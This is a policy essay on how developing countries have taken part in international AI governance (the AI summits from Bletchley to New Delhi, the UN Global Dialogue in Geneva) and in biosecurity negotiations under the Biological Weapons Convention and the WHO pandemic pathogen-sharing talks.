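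Some of those cases are familiar from debates about everyday harm, such as police use of facial recognition in Uganda and false audio clips during Kenya's 2022 election. Others concern armed conflict. The researchers fear that groups such as Boko Haram, which attack military bases, could seize weapons that use AI. They also discuss mercenaries in the Sahel and extremists who make propaganda with freely available models. Based on this wider list, they propose an African safety institute and a yearly security forum.

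One of their headings includes "loss of control", which in frontier research usually means that an AI system acts against the will of the people in charge of it. The examples under it are autonomous drones that kill civilians and weapons that fall into the wrong hands, so the phrase suggests more agreement with northern researchers than the examples support. African researchers have still argued directly for attention to the most advanced systems. Abungu, another of the 25, co-wrote the 2024 paper *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Segun and colleagues cite it when they argue that existing vulnerabilities could make AI risks more severe in Africa, even though fewer people there use the technology.

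Segun and colleagues share some of Orembo's worries. They warn that a preoccupation with technical safety could lead governments to neglect AI's social and economic effects, and that this neglect would hurt Africa more than most regions. To address this, Orembo wants testers to give much more weight to deployment, while Segun and colleagues keep both kinds of risk in one programme.

Rachel Adams, who co-wrote the African agenda, has also questioned the speed of AI development, a complaint more common among people who fear catastrophe. At the New Delhi summit, where India put development at the centre, she told a reporter, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down." Davison (2026) reports in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* that she also asked whose view of the pace of change the world was listening to. She described a southern "third way" that starts from safe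 and useful tools for development rather than a race for the most powerful models. Someone who wants to slow that race because of job losses could support the same policy as someone who fears extinction.

### Priorities, definitions or who was asked

Researchers disagree mainly about priorities. Orembo and Segun and colleagues all accept that a model that helps make weapons and a welfare system that treats people unfairly are both problems. The definition of "safety" matters because governments fund safety institutes and companies give them early access to models. If unfair lending does not count as a safety problem, those institutes are unlikely to spend money on it. Poll results depend more on who was asked, and online samples make the South look more hopeful than Pew's face-to-face interviews do.

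Whichever definition it prefers, a government with ten skilled testers has to choose between tasks such as checking a medical chatbot in Hausa and finding out whether a new model helps hackers. The chatbot is probably the better choice. British and American institutes already test models for hacking ability, and a safer model protects Nigerians too, but those institutes are unlikely to test the chatbot in Hausa. On this reasoning, southern governments can concentrate on deployment even if they believe the frontier risks are larger.

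But that division of labour depends on northern testers continuing their work and sharing their findings. Companies give the institutes access to models voluntarily, as Orembo points out, and could withdraw it. A country that relies entirely on other people's tests would then not know how dangerous a model was or how to find out.

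## How the AI summits changed between Bletchley and New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit in November 2023 to discuss serious risks from frontier models. In February 2026 India hosted the fourth, where governments adopted a declaration that contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Several accounts of the New Delhi summit, mostly Indian and African, credit India with turning the series towards development. The summit texts and lists of signatories are public, so readers can check when the agenda changed and who was there at the time.

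### Who signed

The table counts countries only. "Southern" here means members of the G77 other than China.

| Summit | Chairs | Countries that signed | Southern | African | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | 28 | 11 (39%) | 3 | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, UK | 27 | 10 (37%) | 3 | China, Brazil |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, India | 58 | 16 (28%) | 7 | United States, UK |
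| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 87 | 38 (44%) | 12 | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |

According to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU took part at Bletchley, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. China, Brazil and Ireland had been at Bletchley but are not on the Seoul list, which does not show whether they declined or sent no minister.

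Both summits also had an inner group. The chair's statement from Bletchley, *Safety Testing* (2023), records that leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed model testing on the second day with ten companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued their own declaration in Seoul, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same governments then agreed to form the network of safety institutes. Singapore was the only southern country among them. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the wider statement at each summit but were outside this group, although Kenya had joined the network by its first meeting in November 2024. Counting signatures therefore overstates how much southern governments took part in the early work on testing.

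Sources differ on how many countries signed the Paris statement. The first list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names only 57 countries. A copy posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) replaces the second Estonia with Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* gives 61 countries, more than either list, so its figure probably includes organisations. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, as ThePrint reported.

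Counts of the New Delhi signatories differ mainly because more countries signed later. India's IT minister first announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and newspapers shortened this to "88 countries". Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed after the summit. An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which the table uses, includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Counting all three, the total is 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. This matches the 91 "countries and international organisations" in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

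Going by the G77 list, southern countries made up slightly less than half of the signatories in New Delhi. This was a clear increase on Paris, where their share had fallen because all 27 EU members signed, compared with six at Bletchley. Research ICT Africa puts the New Delhi signatories at 75% from the Global South and 35% from the North, but these figures add up to 110%. In New Delhi, 25 southern countries signed a summit declaration for the first time, including India's neighbours Bangladesh, Bhutan, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Five southern countries that had signed in Paris did not sign in New Delhi, including Nigeria, which had signed all three earlier texts.

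### What they signed

The four texts, all non-binding, differ a great deal in what governments were willing to put their names to.

| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Only a reference to earlier safety work | Only "potential security aspects" |
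| Testing | Developers to test models; governments to build tools and skills | Outside evaluation, thresholds for severe risk, shared test data | No new commitment | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Access | Bridging the digital divide | Fairly shared benefits; resources for small firms and universities | First of six priorities | First of seven headings |
| Capacity | Support for policies that help developing countries | Education, and joint research with developing countries | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Voluntary guides to training and retraining workers |

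Governments were most specific about the dangers of AI at the Seoul summit. Ministers from countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia agreed that a model could pose a severe risk by helping non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, and they cited the Biological Weapons Convention. They also agreed to identify when such a risk becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. They asked for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. Their signatures are some of the best evidence that governments in the Global South will accept an agenda on extreme risks, although the text was non-binding and so committed them to little.

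The Paris statement contains no such proposals. Its one paragraph on "Trust and Safety" commends the two earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promises work on information integrity and transparency. Most of the rest concerns access, jobs, energy and the public interest. Nine countries, including five from the Global South (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria), launched a platform for public-interest AI. Research ICT Africa reports that the platform received 400 million dollars.

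In New Delhi, governments went further in the same direction. In the declaration's passage on security, they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. Governments mostly "take note of" new initiatives without promising to act on them. These initiatives include a charter on wider access to basic AI resources, a collection of AI applications for other countries to copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

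The New Delhi declaration does not use the phrase "developing countries", which appears in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, although the summit was meant to represent the South. It refers instead to "all countries". The declaration treats affordable access as essential, but it includes no pledge of money and does not single out the countries with the least. It also does not mention human rights, which appear in all three earlier texts.

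### Whether the southern host made the difference

The summit texts changed most sharply between Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, a year before India hosted. Oweke also dates the move from safety towards investment and adoption to Paris. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, describes Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as emphasising frontier risks and safeguards, and credits India with widening the agenda to development. That description is fair for Bletchley and Seoul but not for Paris.

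India co-chaired the Paris summit, so its influence could have begun there, but President Trump had also taken office three weeks earlier. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a mood of deregulation and hostility to safety in Paris and connects it to Trump's first hundred days. The French government also had industrial reasons to prefer investment. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, recalls that President Macron's boasts about French AI companies dominated news coverage of the summit.

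A better test would compare a southern host with a northern one at about the same time. The closest comparison is the G7 summit at Évian, France, four months after New Delhi. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that AI discussions there concentrated on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Later that June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Both meetings had rich hosts, and in this account neither focused on catastrophic risk. France may have repeated its own preferences from 2025, so this single comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that the retreat from safety would have happened without India.

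The host probably had more influence over who came. A government in Dhaka or Kathmandu has closer ties to New Delhi than to London, and a "development-first" government would rather talk about farming and schools than model testing. India also emphasized access more than France had. Even so, the declaration was mild enough that both the United States and China signed it, the first time both had signed since Bletchley. In Paris, the United States had refused to sign a text that included commitments on inclusion and sustainability. India may have left out stronger language to get the American signature, but this is a guess without the drafts.

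India also had its own interests. The AI Now Institute argued before the summit that Indian officials wanted to lead a "third way" between the American and Chinese models while courting investment from American technology companies. It also pointed out that India exports its own software platforms to other southern countries. It cited India's open digital payments system, which Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate, as an example of how public-interest technology can end up in private hands. A southern host may therefore want investment and prestige from a summit, much as France did.

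### Invitation lists, companies and follow-up

Critics had complained since Bletchley that the hosts decided who could attend. According to the AI Now Institute, the summits were usually invitation-only, and governments and companies consistently held closed meetings on the second day, with very few people from civil society present. New Delhi was the first summit to admit the general public. The organisers also accredited civil-society groups' sessions and put them on the main programme.

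Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society could not attend the New Delhi summit on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. They also found little connection between the public sessions and the decisions. Alanoca and Okolo add that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The Global Network Initiative and a centre at National Law University Delhi, the two organisations behind the article by Hickok and colleagues and a side event in New Delhi, want a larger role for groups like themselves. That gives them a stake in this criticism, but Alanoca and Okolo report the same exclusion.

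India's organisers measured the summit's success by its size. The Week reports that about 118 countries took part and more than 500,000 people visited. The organisers also announced over 250 billion dollars in infrastructure pledges. The number of countries was not much of an advance, since more than 100 had been represented in Paris. The number of visitors can't be compared with the roughly 100 participants at Bletchley, because New Delhi included a public exhibition while Bletchley was a closed meeting of ministers. The investment total does not show how much, if any, would reach poorer countries.

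The complaint about follow-up applies to all four summits. Hickok and colleagues point out that the series has no secretariat, no open process for choosing hosts, and nobody who checks whether governments keep their promises. Each host can drop its predecessor's agenda, as seems to have happened with the Seoul thresholds, so the expertise a small ministry in the Global South builds up for one summit may be of little use at the next. Research ICT Africa criticises New Delhi in particular for producing no new coalition of governments, whereas Seoul had led to the network of safety institutes and Paris to a coalition on AI's environmental effects.

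### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

At the UN, countries do not depend on a host's invitation. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, reports that delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations attended. The UN also gives 163 countries. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives "over 100", and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives more than 170.

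If all 163 were UN members, 84% of the membership attended, compared with 63% of parties at the biological weapons meeting in December 2025. Later sessions may attract fewer, since a first meeting with ministers and company executives is an unusual draw. African participants complained that frequent visa refusals keep their experts out of such meetings and proposed "AI passports", according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

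UN Secretary-General Guterres opened the meeting by appealing for a global system of AI governance. He asked for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries, and data centres that run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke for the United States about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition and asked for AI governance based on human rights, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported.

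Before the meeting, the UN collected over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The figures do not separate northern from southern governments, so they cannot show whether rich and poor countries differed. They do suggest that a forum with more governments will not necessarily spend more time on safety, and that adding civil society may shift the agenda differently than adding governments would.

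The requests in the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) fit that ranking. The centre described AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the South. It asked states to:

- treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control its use and share in the gains;
- finance AI infrastructure, including through a proposed Global Fund on AI;
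- expand partnerships for building capacity, including between southern countries;
- make the sharing of knowledge and technology mandatory;
- promote open-source AI that people can adapt to local languages and cultures;
- make national rules compatible without making them identical;
- enable developing countries to take a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

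Only the last request is directly about safety, and it concerns who designs the tests more than which dangers they cover. But the centre also wanted countries to have institutions able to "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems. Such an institution could check whether a model helps users with weapons as well as whether it makes errors in a local language, so capacity funding could serve both agendas if governments spent some of it on testing.

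Two networks of civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, were more confrontational. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that they jointly complained of "AI extractivism", in which southern countries provide labour, minerals, energy and land for the AI industry but get little benefit or control in return. They wanted states to adopt the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities from climate negotiations. Under this principle, all countries have duties, but those that contributed most to a problem and are most able to act do more. The groups also asked for public investment in computing power and for accountability along the supply chain.

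Applying the climate principle to AI safety would put most of the burden on the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. The principle is less useful for deciding who should control a cheap biological design tool that a developer in any country could release. Civil-society groups, as well as governments, drew attention to severe risks of this kind. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* includes a request for "red lines", or prohibitions, on uses such as mass biometric surveillance, lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

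### The "Dialogue of Dialogues" and what Geneva decided

The phrase "Dialogue of Dialogues" first appears as the title of the closing session in the UN's programme, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, but Chatham House treats it as a proposal that came out of the meeting. Under that proposal, the UN would connect existing AI initiatives through a partnerships hub without becoming a regulator, and groups of countries could share computing power or agree on standards for watermarks and deepfake detection.

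Costa Rica suggested starting modestly, with "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and evaluation methods in several languages. An official in San José could then read a British test report and know what its risk rating meant in Costa Rican terms. The suggestion is attractive because it requires neither a treaty nor the consent of the two leading AI powers. But as Chatham House acknowledges, it would not constrain those powers, and badly managed coalitions could fragment the rules further.

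Geneva produced no binding decision. The co-chairs published a summary, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they saw "four areas of emerging convergence", including the need to build capacity as well as access, and the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills that affect which countries can develop and govern AI. The summary reflects the co-chairs' reading of the discussion, so governments are free to disagree with it. Supporters can cite it in later negotiations, but the Global Fund on AI is still only a proposal.

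The Dialogue's second session is due in May 2027 in New York, which should make it easier for the smallest states to attend. Tanner and colleagues expect it to coincide with the review of the Global Digital Compact, but Oweke puts the review no earlier than October 2027. The UN has authorised no sessions beyond the second, so Southern governments that see the Dialogue as their best route into AI governance have to win its renewal as well as argue for what it should do.

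### Plans for the Swiss summit

The summit series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It will take place back-to-back with the UN telecommunication agency's yearly AI for Good summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government has announced two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", as Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate.

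Oweke saw early signs that Switzerland would return to a focus on safety and security. The published priorities only partly support this, since they mention safety again, but alongside prosperity. Rösti has also said that Switzerland wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries. If the Geneva declaration brings back catastrophic risk, the change of host will again be only one possible reason, because models will have become more capable since New Delhi.

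The running costs should be about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors will not have undue influence over the event. It has not yet published a list of invited states or a draft declaration. Alanoca and Okolo warn that visas and the cost of staying in Geneva could keep out people who were able to attend in New Delhi, and they ask the hosts to support those who need help. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is a G77 member with a large AI industry to promote, and it is much richer than most of the group.

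## What developing countries have asked for in biosecurity negotiations

Southern governments had little part in the early work on AI testing, but they have been involved in the main biosecurity negotiations for decades. Nearly all of them belong to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Brazilian ambassadors chair the BWC's working group and co-chair the WHO talks on sharing pathogens. Developing countries' requests have changed little. In the BWC, they want equipment, materials and training for peaceful biology. At the WHO, they want vaccines, tests and medicines in return for the pathogens they supply. They have obtained some of this, but much less than might be expected for such a large group of countries.

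### How cooperation entered the treaty

Bulgaria and other Soviet-bloc states added a clause on peaceful cooperation to a draft of the biological weapons treaty in 1971, two years into the negotiations. They followed the wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Brazil and other non-aligned states then proposed amendments. One required parties to cooperate in the "development and application" of advances in biology, which the sponsors hoped would narrow the gap with richer countries. According to the preprint *BWC Article X* (2025), the proposal does not appear to have met much opposition.

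Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop and apply discoveries that prevent disease. The article's second paragraph requires governments to carry out the treaty without hampering each other's economic or technological development.

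This is a rare case in which a southern proposal can be traced from a draft into binding law. But the concession committed the richer states to little. Each government decides for itself whether it is in a position to help, the article specifies no amount of money, and no official body checks what governments have done. The amendment also gave states that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join, which suited the treaty's sponsors.

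Article X became more contentious as the non-aligned group grew stronger. The group's members began to interpret the article as a duty to support their development, and from 1986 the treaty's review conferences added requests for training, disease surveillance and vaccine production. In 2011 the treaty's members encouraged each other to report on their cooperation every two years. By 2024, only 12 states, the EU and the Global Partnership (a donor group that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction) had done so, filing 39 reports in total.

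The 2011 conference also set up a database where members can ask for help or offer it. It holds 76 requests and 30 offers, which do not match well. Requests are mostly for stronger laboratories and health services, or for biological materials and technology, while offers tend to be for help with laws and with preventing the spread of weapons.

The preprint draws on 35 interviews with 48 people from 26 countries, held between June 2024 and January 2025. Delegates from non-aligned and poorer countries often described the treaty as a bargain in which states give up biological weapons in return for access to biology for peaceful purposes. Interviewees from richer countries more often called it a disarmament treaty and thought that help under Article X should concentrate on deliberate attacks. The treaty's text supports parts of both readings. It clearly covers peaceful biology in general, but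 it does not oblige one country to equip a particular hospital in another.

### Export controls and the failed protocol

A fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow anthrax. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties from helping anyone make biological weapons, so many governments require companies to get a licence before exporting fermenters. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries formed in 1985, keeps common lists of the goods its members control.

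In 1994 the BWC's members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol that would add binding compliance checks to the treaty. Cooperation under Article X was one of its four topics, and export controls became one of its most bitter disputes. Most states agreed that controls helped to stop the spread of weapons, but some considered the Australia Group discriminatory because a small number of exporters decided which goods developing countries could buy and did not have to explain a refusal. China and several other states called in 1994 for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. They saw little reason for members to screen each other's orders if inspectors were going to check every member's laboratories.

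Supporters of controls replied that Article III makes each exporting state responsible for what it sells. An inspection shows only what a laboratory is doing on the day of the visit, while a licensing officer has to judge how a buyer might use a machine over its working life. This is a good reason to keep some controls even under a treaty with verification. It does not justify keeping the reasons for a refusal secret, because an honest buyer can't address a concern without knowing what it is.

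Developing countries proposed a body to settle complaints about refused transfers and a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review how states carried out Article X. Western governments resisted giving such a committee power to judge their compliance or prescribe new measures. Their objection was consistent with their view of Article III, but it meant that members who wanted help would depend entirely on the judgement of those who might provide it.

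The negotiations collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and military secrets. They also feared that the protocol would weaken existing export controls. *BWC Article X* suggests that the export dispute may have slowed progress on other subjects. Developing countries' demands therefore probably made agreement harder, but the United States made the final decision to stop.

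### How much export controls obstruct peaceful biology

Cuba, Iran and Venezuela are the most persistent critics of transfer restrictions. They argue that American sanctions and embargoes block medical supplies and violate Article X. The United States replies that it does not restrict transfers for legitimate purposes and already provides a good deal of assistance. Governments use sanctions to punish a state and export controls to prevent misuse, but the effect on a laboratory that needs a reagent may be the same.

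Interviewees in *BWC Article X* broadly supported export controls across regions and income groups. Some non-aligned delegates said controls make trade easier because they reassure a seller that the buyer handles dangerous material safely. Several donors and independent experts thought reports of export refusals were exaggerated and pointed to official data showing very few. One independent expert disagreed and described serious obstacles to buying equipment for medical research, including vaccine development.

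The official data cannot settle this because a manufacturer that fears trouble with the US government may decline an order from Cuba without applying for a licence, so no government records a refusal. The interviews are also incomplete. Participants included six US State Department officials but nobody from the governments of Cuba, Iran or Venezuela, whose views the researchers took from published statements. The broad support they found is good evidence that most developing countries do not want to abolish controls, though it is weak evidence about the few that complain most.

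Developing countries also differ among themselves. Argentina, India and Mexico belong to the Australia Group and help write its export control lists. For most African countries, a shortage of money and trained staff is probably a bigger obstacle than export licences. The non-aligned group puts sanctions near the top of its demands, but this may reflect the priorities of its most heavily sanctioned members rather than those of Malawi or Niger.

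Cooperation can also expose a country to accusations. In 2022 Russia claimed that US-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine violated the convention. Ukraine and the United States denied it, noting that they had documented the work publicly for years. Several governments warned that such claims could discourage the kind of partnerships Article X is meant to encourage. A small country considering foreign help with a high-security laboratory now has to weigh the risk of similar accusations.

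### The working group under a Brazilian chair

At the 2022 review conference, members created the current working group and agreed in principle to set up a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. Cooperation, which developing countries had sought, comes first in the group's mandate, ahead of verification. Members still had to decide what the mechanism would do and who would pay for it.

Canada and the Philippines, which lead this part of the talks, proposed a compromise in which a steering group of 20 states would manage the programme and a voluntary fund, with extra staff to support the work. All members could raise concerns at an annual meeting. Iran and the non-aligned group still favour a version of the old Cooperation Committee, but most proposals have converged on a body that arranges help without judging compliance or ruling on refused transfers. The compromise would give developing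 countries a better way to ask for assistance, but it would not add a way to challenge a refused transfer.

The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, wanted to settle this mechanism, and another to review scientific developments, at a special conference before turning to harder subjects. The plan seemed to have wide support in December 2024 but failed to win consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that a year later the group again ran out of time to adopt its final report, and that the chair announced an extra session.

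At that session, in February 2026, delegates discussed the cooperation fund and how to share costs. CBW Events (2026) describes a proposal to combine the Article X database with two planned online tools in a single portal, with voluntary contributions covering the set-up costs. A small ministry would then not have to search several systems. But if the fund is also voluntary, donors can still decide each year how much to give, much as they have since the treaty took effect in 1975.

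*BWC at 50* (Sharma, 2025), an article by a research intern at an Indian defence institute, finds that developing countries' statements to the group focus mainly on Article X and the yearly confidence-building reports. The non-aligned states argued that COVID-19 had exposed the weakness of cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Laos described access to scientific resources as a "legal right". Mozambique, speaking for African states, asked for resources to build up institutions and for changes to the reporting forms. India paid more attention to national measures, such as monitoring dangerous research and training emergency workers.

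Sharma infers from this emphasis that southern states struggle to obtain biotechnology. That may be true, but speeches show what a government wants to talk about, and a record of refused or unfilled requests would be better evidence. She also reports that 111 states filed confidence-building reports in 2025 and most of the 78 members that did not file were southern. This is not enough to show that southern states are less willing to report. About two-thirds of members belong to the non-aligned group, so roughly 52 of the 78 would come from it even if every group reported at the same rate.

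Her strongest argument is that Article X cannot work properly without binding checks on compliance, because suppliers hesitate to transfer technology that has both peaceful and military uses. Suppliers would find a verified buyer easier to trust, but this approach makes cooperation wait for an agreement that members have failed to reach since the 1990s, even though training and disease surveillance can go ahead without one.

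In August 2026, delegations made progress on the science mechanism, but transfer controls remained "deeply contested", according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some states prioritized easier access to materials and technology, while others insisted on their sovereign right to stop transfers that could help someone make a weapon. States held essentially the same positions in the 1990s.

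Much of the August work took place in small informal groups, and a country with one delegate can follow only one of them at a time. The session closed on 21 August with a procedural report, and a seventh revision of the draft final report followed six days later (CBW Events, 2026). Five days of negotiation remained before the 2027 review conference, at the tenth session on 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). Because the group has repeatedly missed deadlines, a narrow agreement that postpones transfers again is more likely than a settlement of the export dispute.

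### Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples

Developing countries have had more success when they controlled something that others needed. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to a WHO network free of charge so its laboratories could track changes in the viruses and prepare strains for vaccine makers. Late in 2006, Indonesia learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample of H5N1 bird flu. More people had died of H5N1 in Indonesia than in any other country, but Indonesians had no assurance they could buy the vaccine in a pandemic.

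Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sharing virus samples. She argued that Indonesia had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory, and that poor countries were giving away the raw material for products that only rich countries could afford. Critics replied that the refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Without recent strains, laboratories may miss a dangerous mutation or prepare a vaccine against a virus that is no longer circulating.

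Both arguments were sound. The world could make far too little vaccine for a pandemic, and wealthy governments had contracts to buy much of the first output. But withholding samples produced no extra doses and could have delayed a vaccine for every country, including Indonesia, which accepted that risk to its own population in order to change the rules.

WHO members began negotiating new rules in 2007 and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It works mainly through contracts. A vaccine maker that receives samples from the network must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine output to the WHO, reserving at least 10% for sale to the WHO at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to producers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year,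 and most of it goes to laboratories and preparedness in poorer countries.

Governments had shared samples for half a century without any such contracts, and they started to negotiate them within months of Indonesia's refusal, which is strong evidence that the refusal had an influence. Indonesia did not get everything it had asked for, however, and other states negotiated alongside it. The 2009 swine flu pandemic probably helped too, because rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine, which proved Supari's point.

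The framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and it has not yet been tested in a pandemic. Its contracts also depend on a company receiving physical samples, but drug makers increasingly need only the genetic sequence, which a scientist can post online in minutes. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had made public, without waiting for a sample. A new agreement on pathogens therefore has to cover sequence data as well as physical samples.

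### What openness cost southern Africa

South Africa shared its data quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its scientists reported a new variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and the WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had stopped flights from six southern African countries. On 29 November, just before the region's summer tourist season, the United States began barring most travellers from eight countries there.

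South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments' travel bans were punishing the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. The bans were also poorly aimed, because they restricted the countries that had found Omicron more than other countries where it was already spreading. Dutch laboratories soon found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before the bans began. Governments hoped the bans would gain time for booster campaigns, which was a reasonable aim while nobody knew how severe Omicron was.

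Under the International Health Regulations, governments are supposed to base travel bans on scientific evidence, but there are no penalties if they don't. South Africa continued to publish sequences after the bans, so its case does not prove that bans make countries secretive. But the bans do give health ministers elsewhere a reason to wait for more tests before reporting something unusual. A guaranteed share of vaccines would not remove that reason, because it would not compensate hotels and airlines for a season's lost income.

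### How the new system would work

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). No country can sign the agreement until members finish the annex.

Negotiators have come close to agreeing on the order of steps after a country finds a dangerous pathogen, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Scientists would identify the pathogen and assess its risk, and the government would notify the WHO. Authorised laboratories and databases would then make samples and genetic sequences available, each with a permanent identifier so that others could trace its use. The article also reports that states have not agreed whether these steps would be legally required. Ramakrishnan relies partly on unnamed delegates and writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group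 that supports developing countries in the talks.

The agreement already sets the main benefit. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its current production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests, donating at least half and reserving the rest at affordable prices. For a factory making ten million doses a month, the target would be two million doses a month, at least one million of them free. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, quotes these terms and notes that the annex still has to define a participating manufacturer.

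That definition matters more than the percentage. Most of the remaining dispute follows from whether a company must sign an agreement before downloading a sequence. A company that doesn't have to sign may develop a vaccine and owe the WHO nothing. Signing first commits a share of a company's output before anyone knows how scarce the vaccine will be.

### What each side wants

At the opening of the September 2026 round, southern blocs asked for legal certainty, and nearly all of them wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports statements from Pakistan for the Eastern Mediterranean, Nepal for South-East Asia, and Guyana for four Caribbean states. Algeria, speaking for the 47 countries of the WHO's African region plus Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, did not mention contracts directly but cited the article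 that requires clear terms. Indonesia, speaking for the Group of Equity, a cross-regional alliance of developing countries, argued much as Supari had that what countries receive for sharing a pathogen should be as clear as the terms for sharing it.

The African states favour a "federated" model, in which countries or regional centres would keep control of their pathogens and data. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with the country or centre and a benefit agreement with the WHO, as UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* explains. The model would give suppliers more bargaining power than a single open database would. However, a company might need permission from several centres while an outbreak is growing, unless they all use the same contract.

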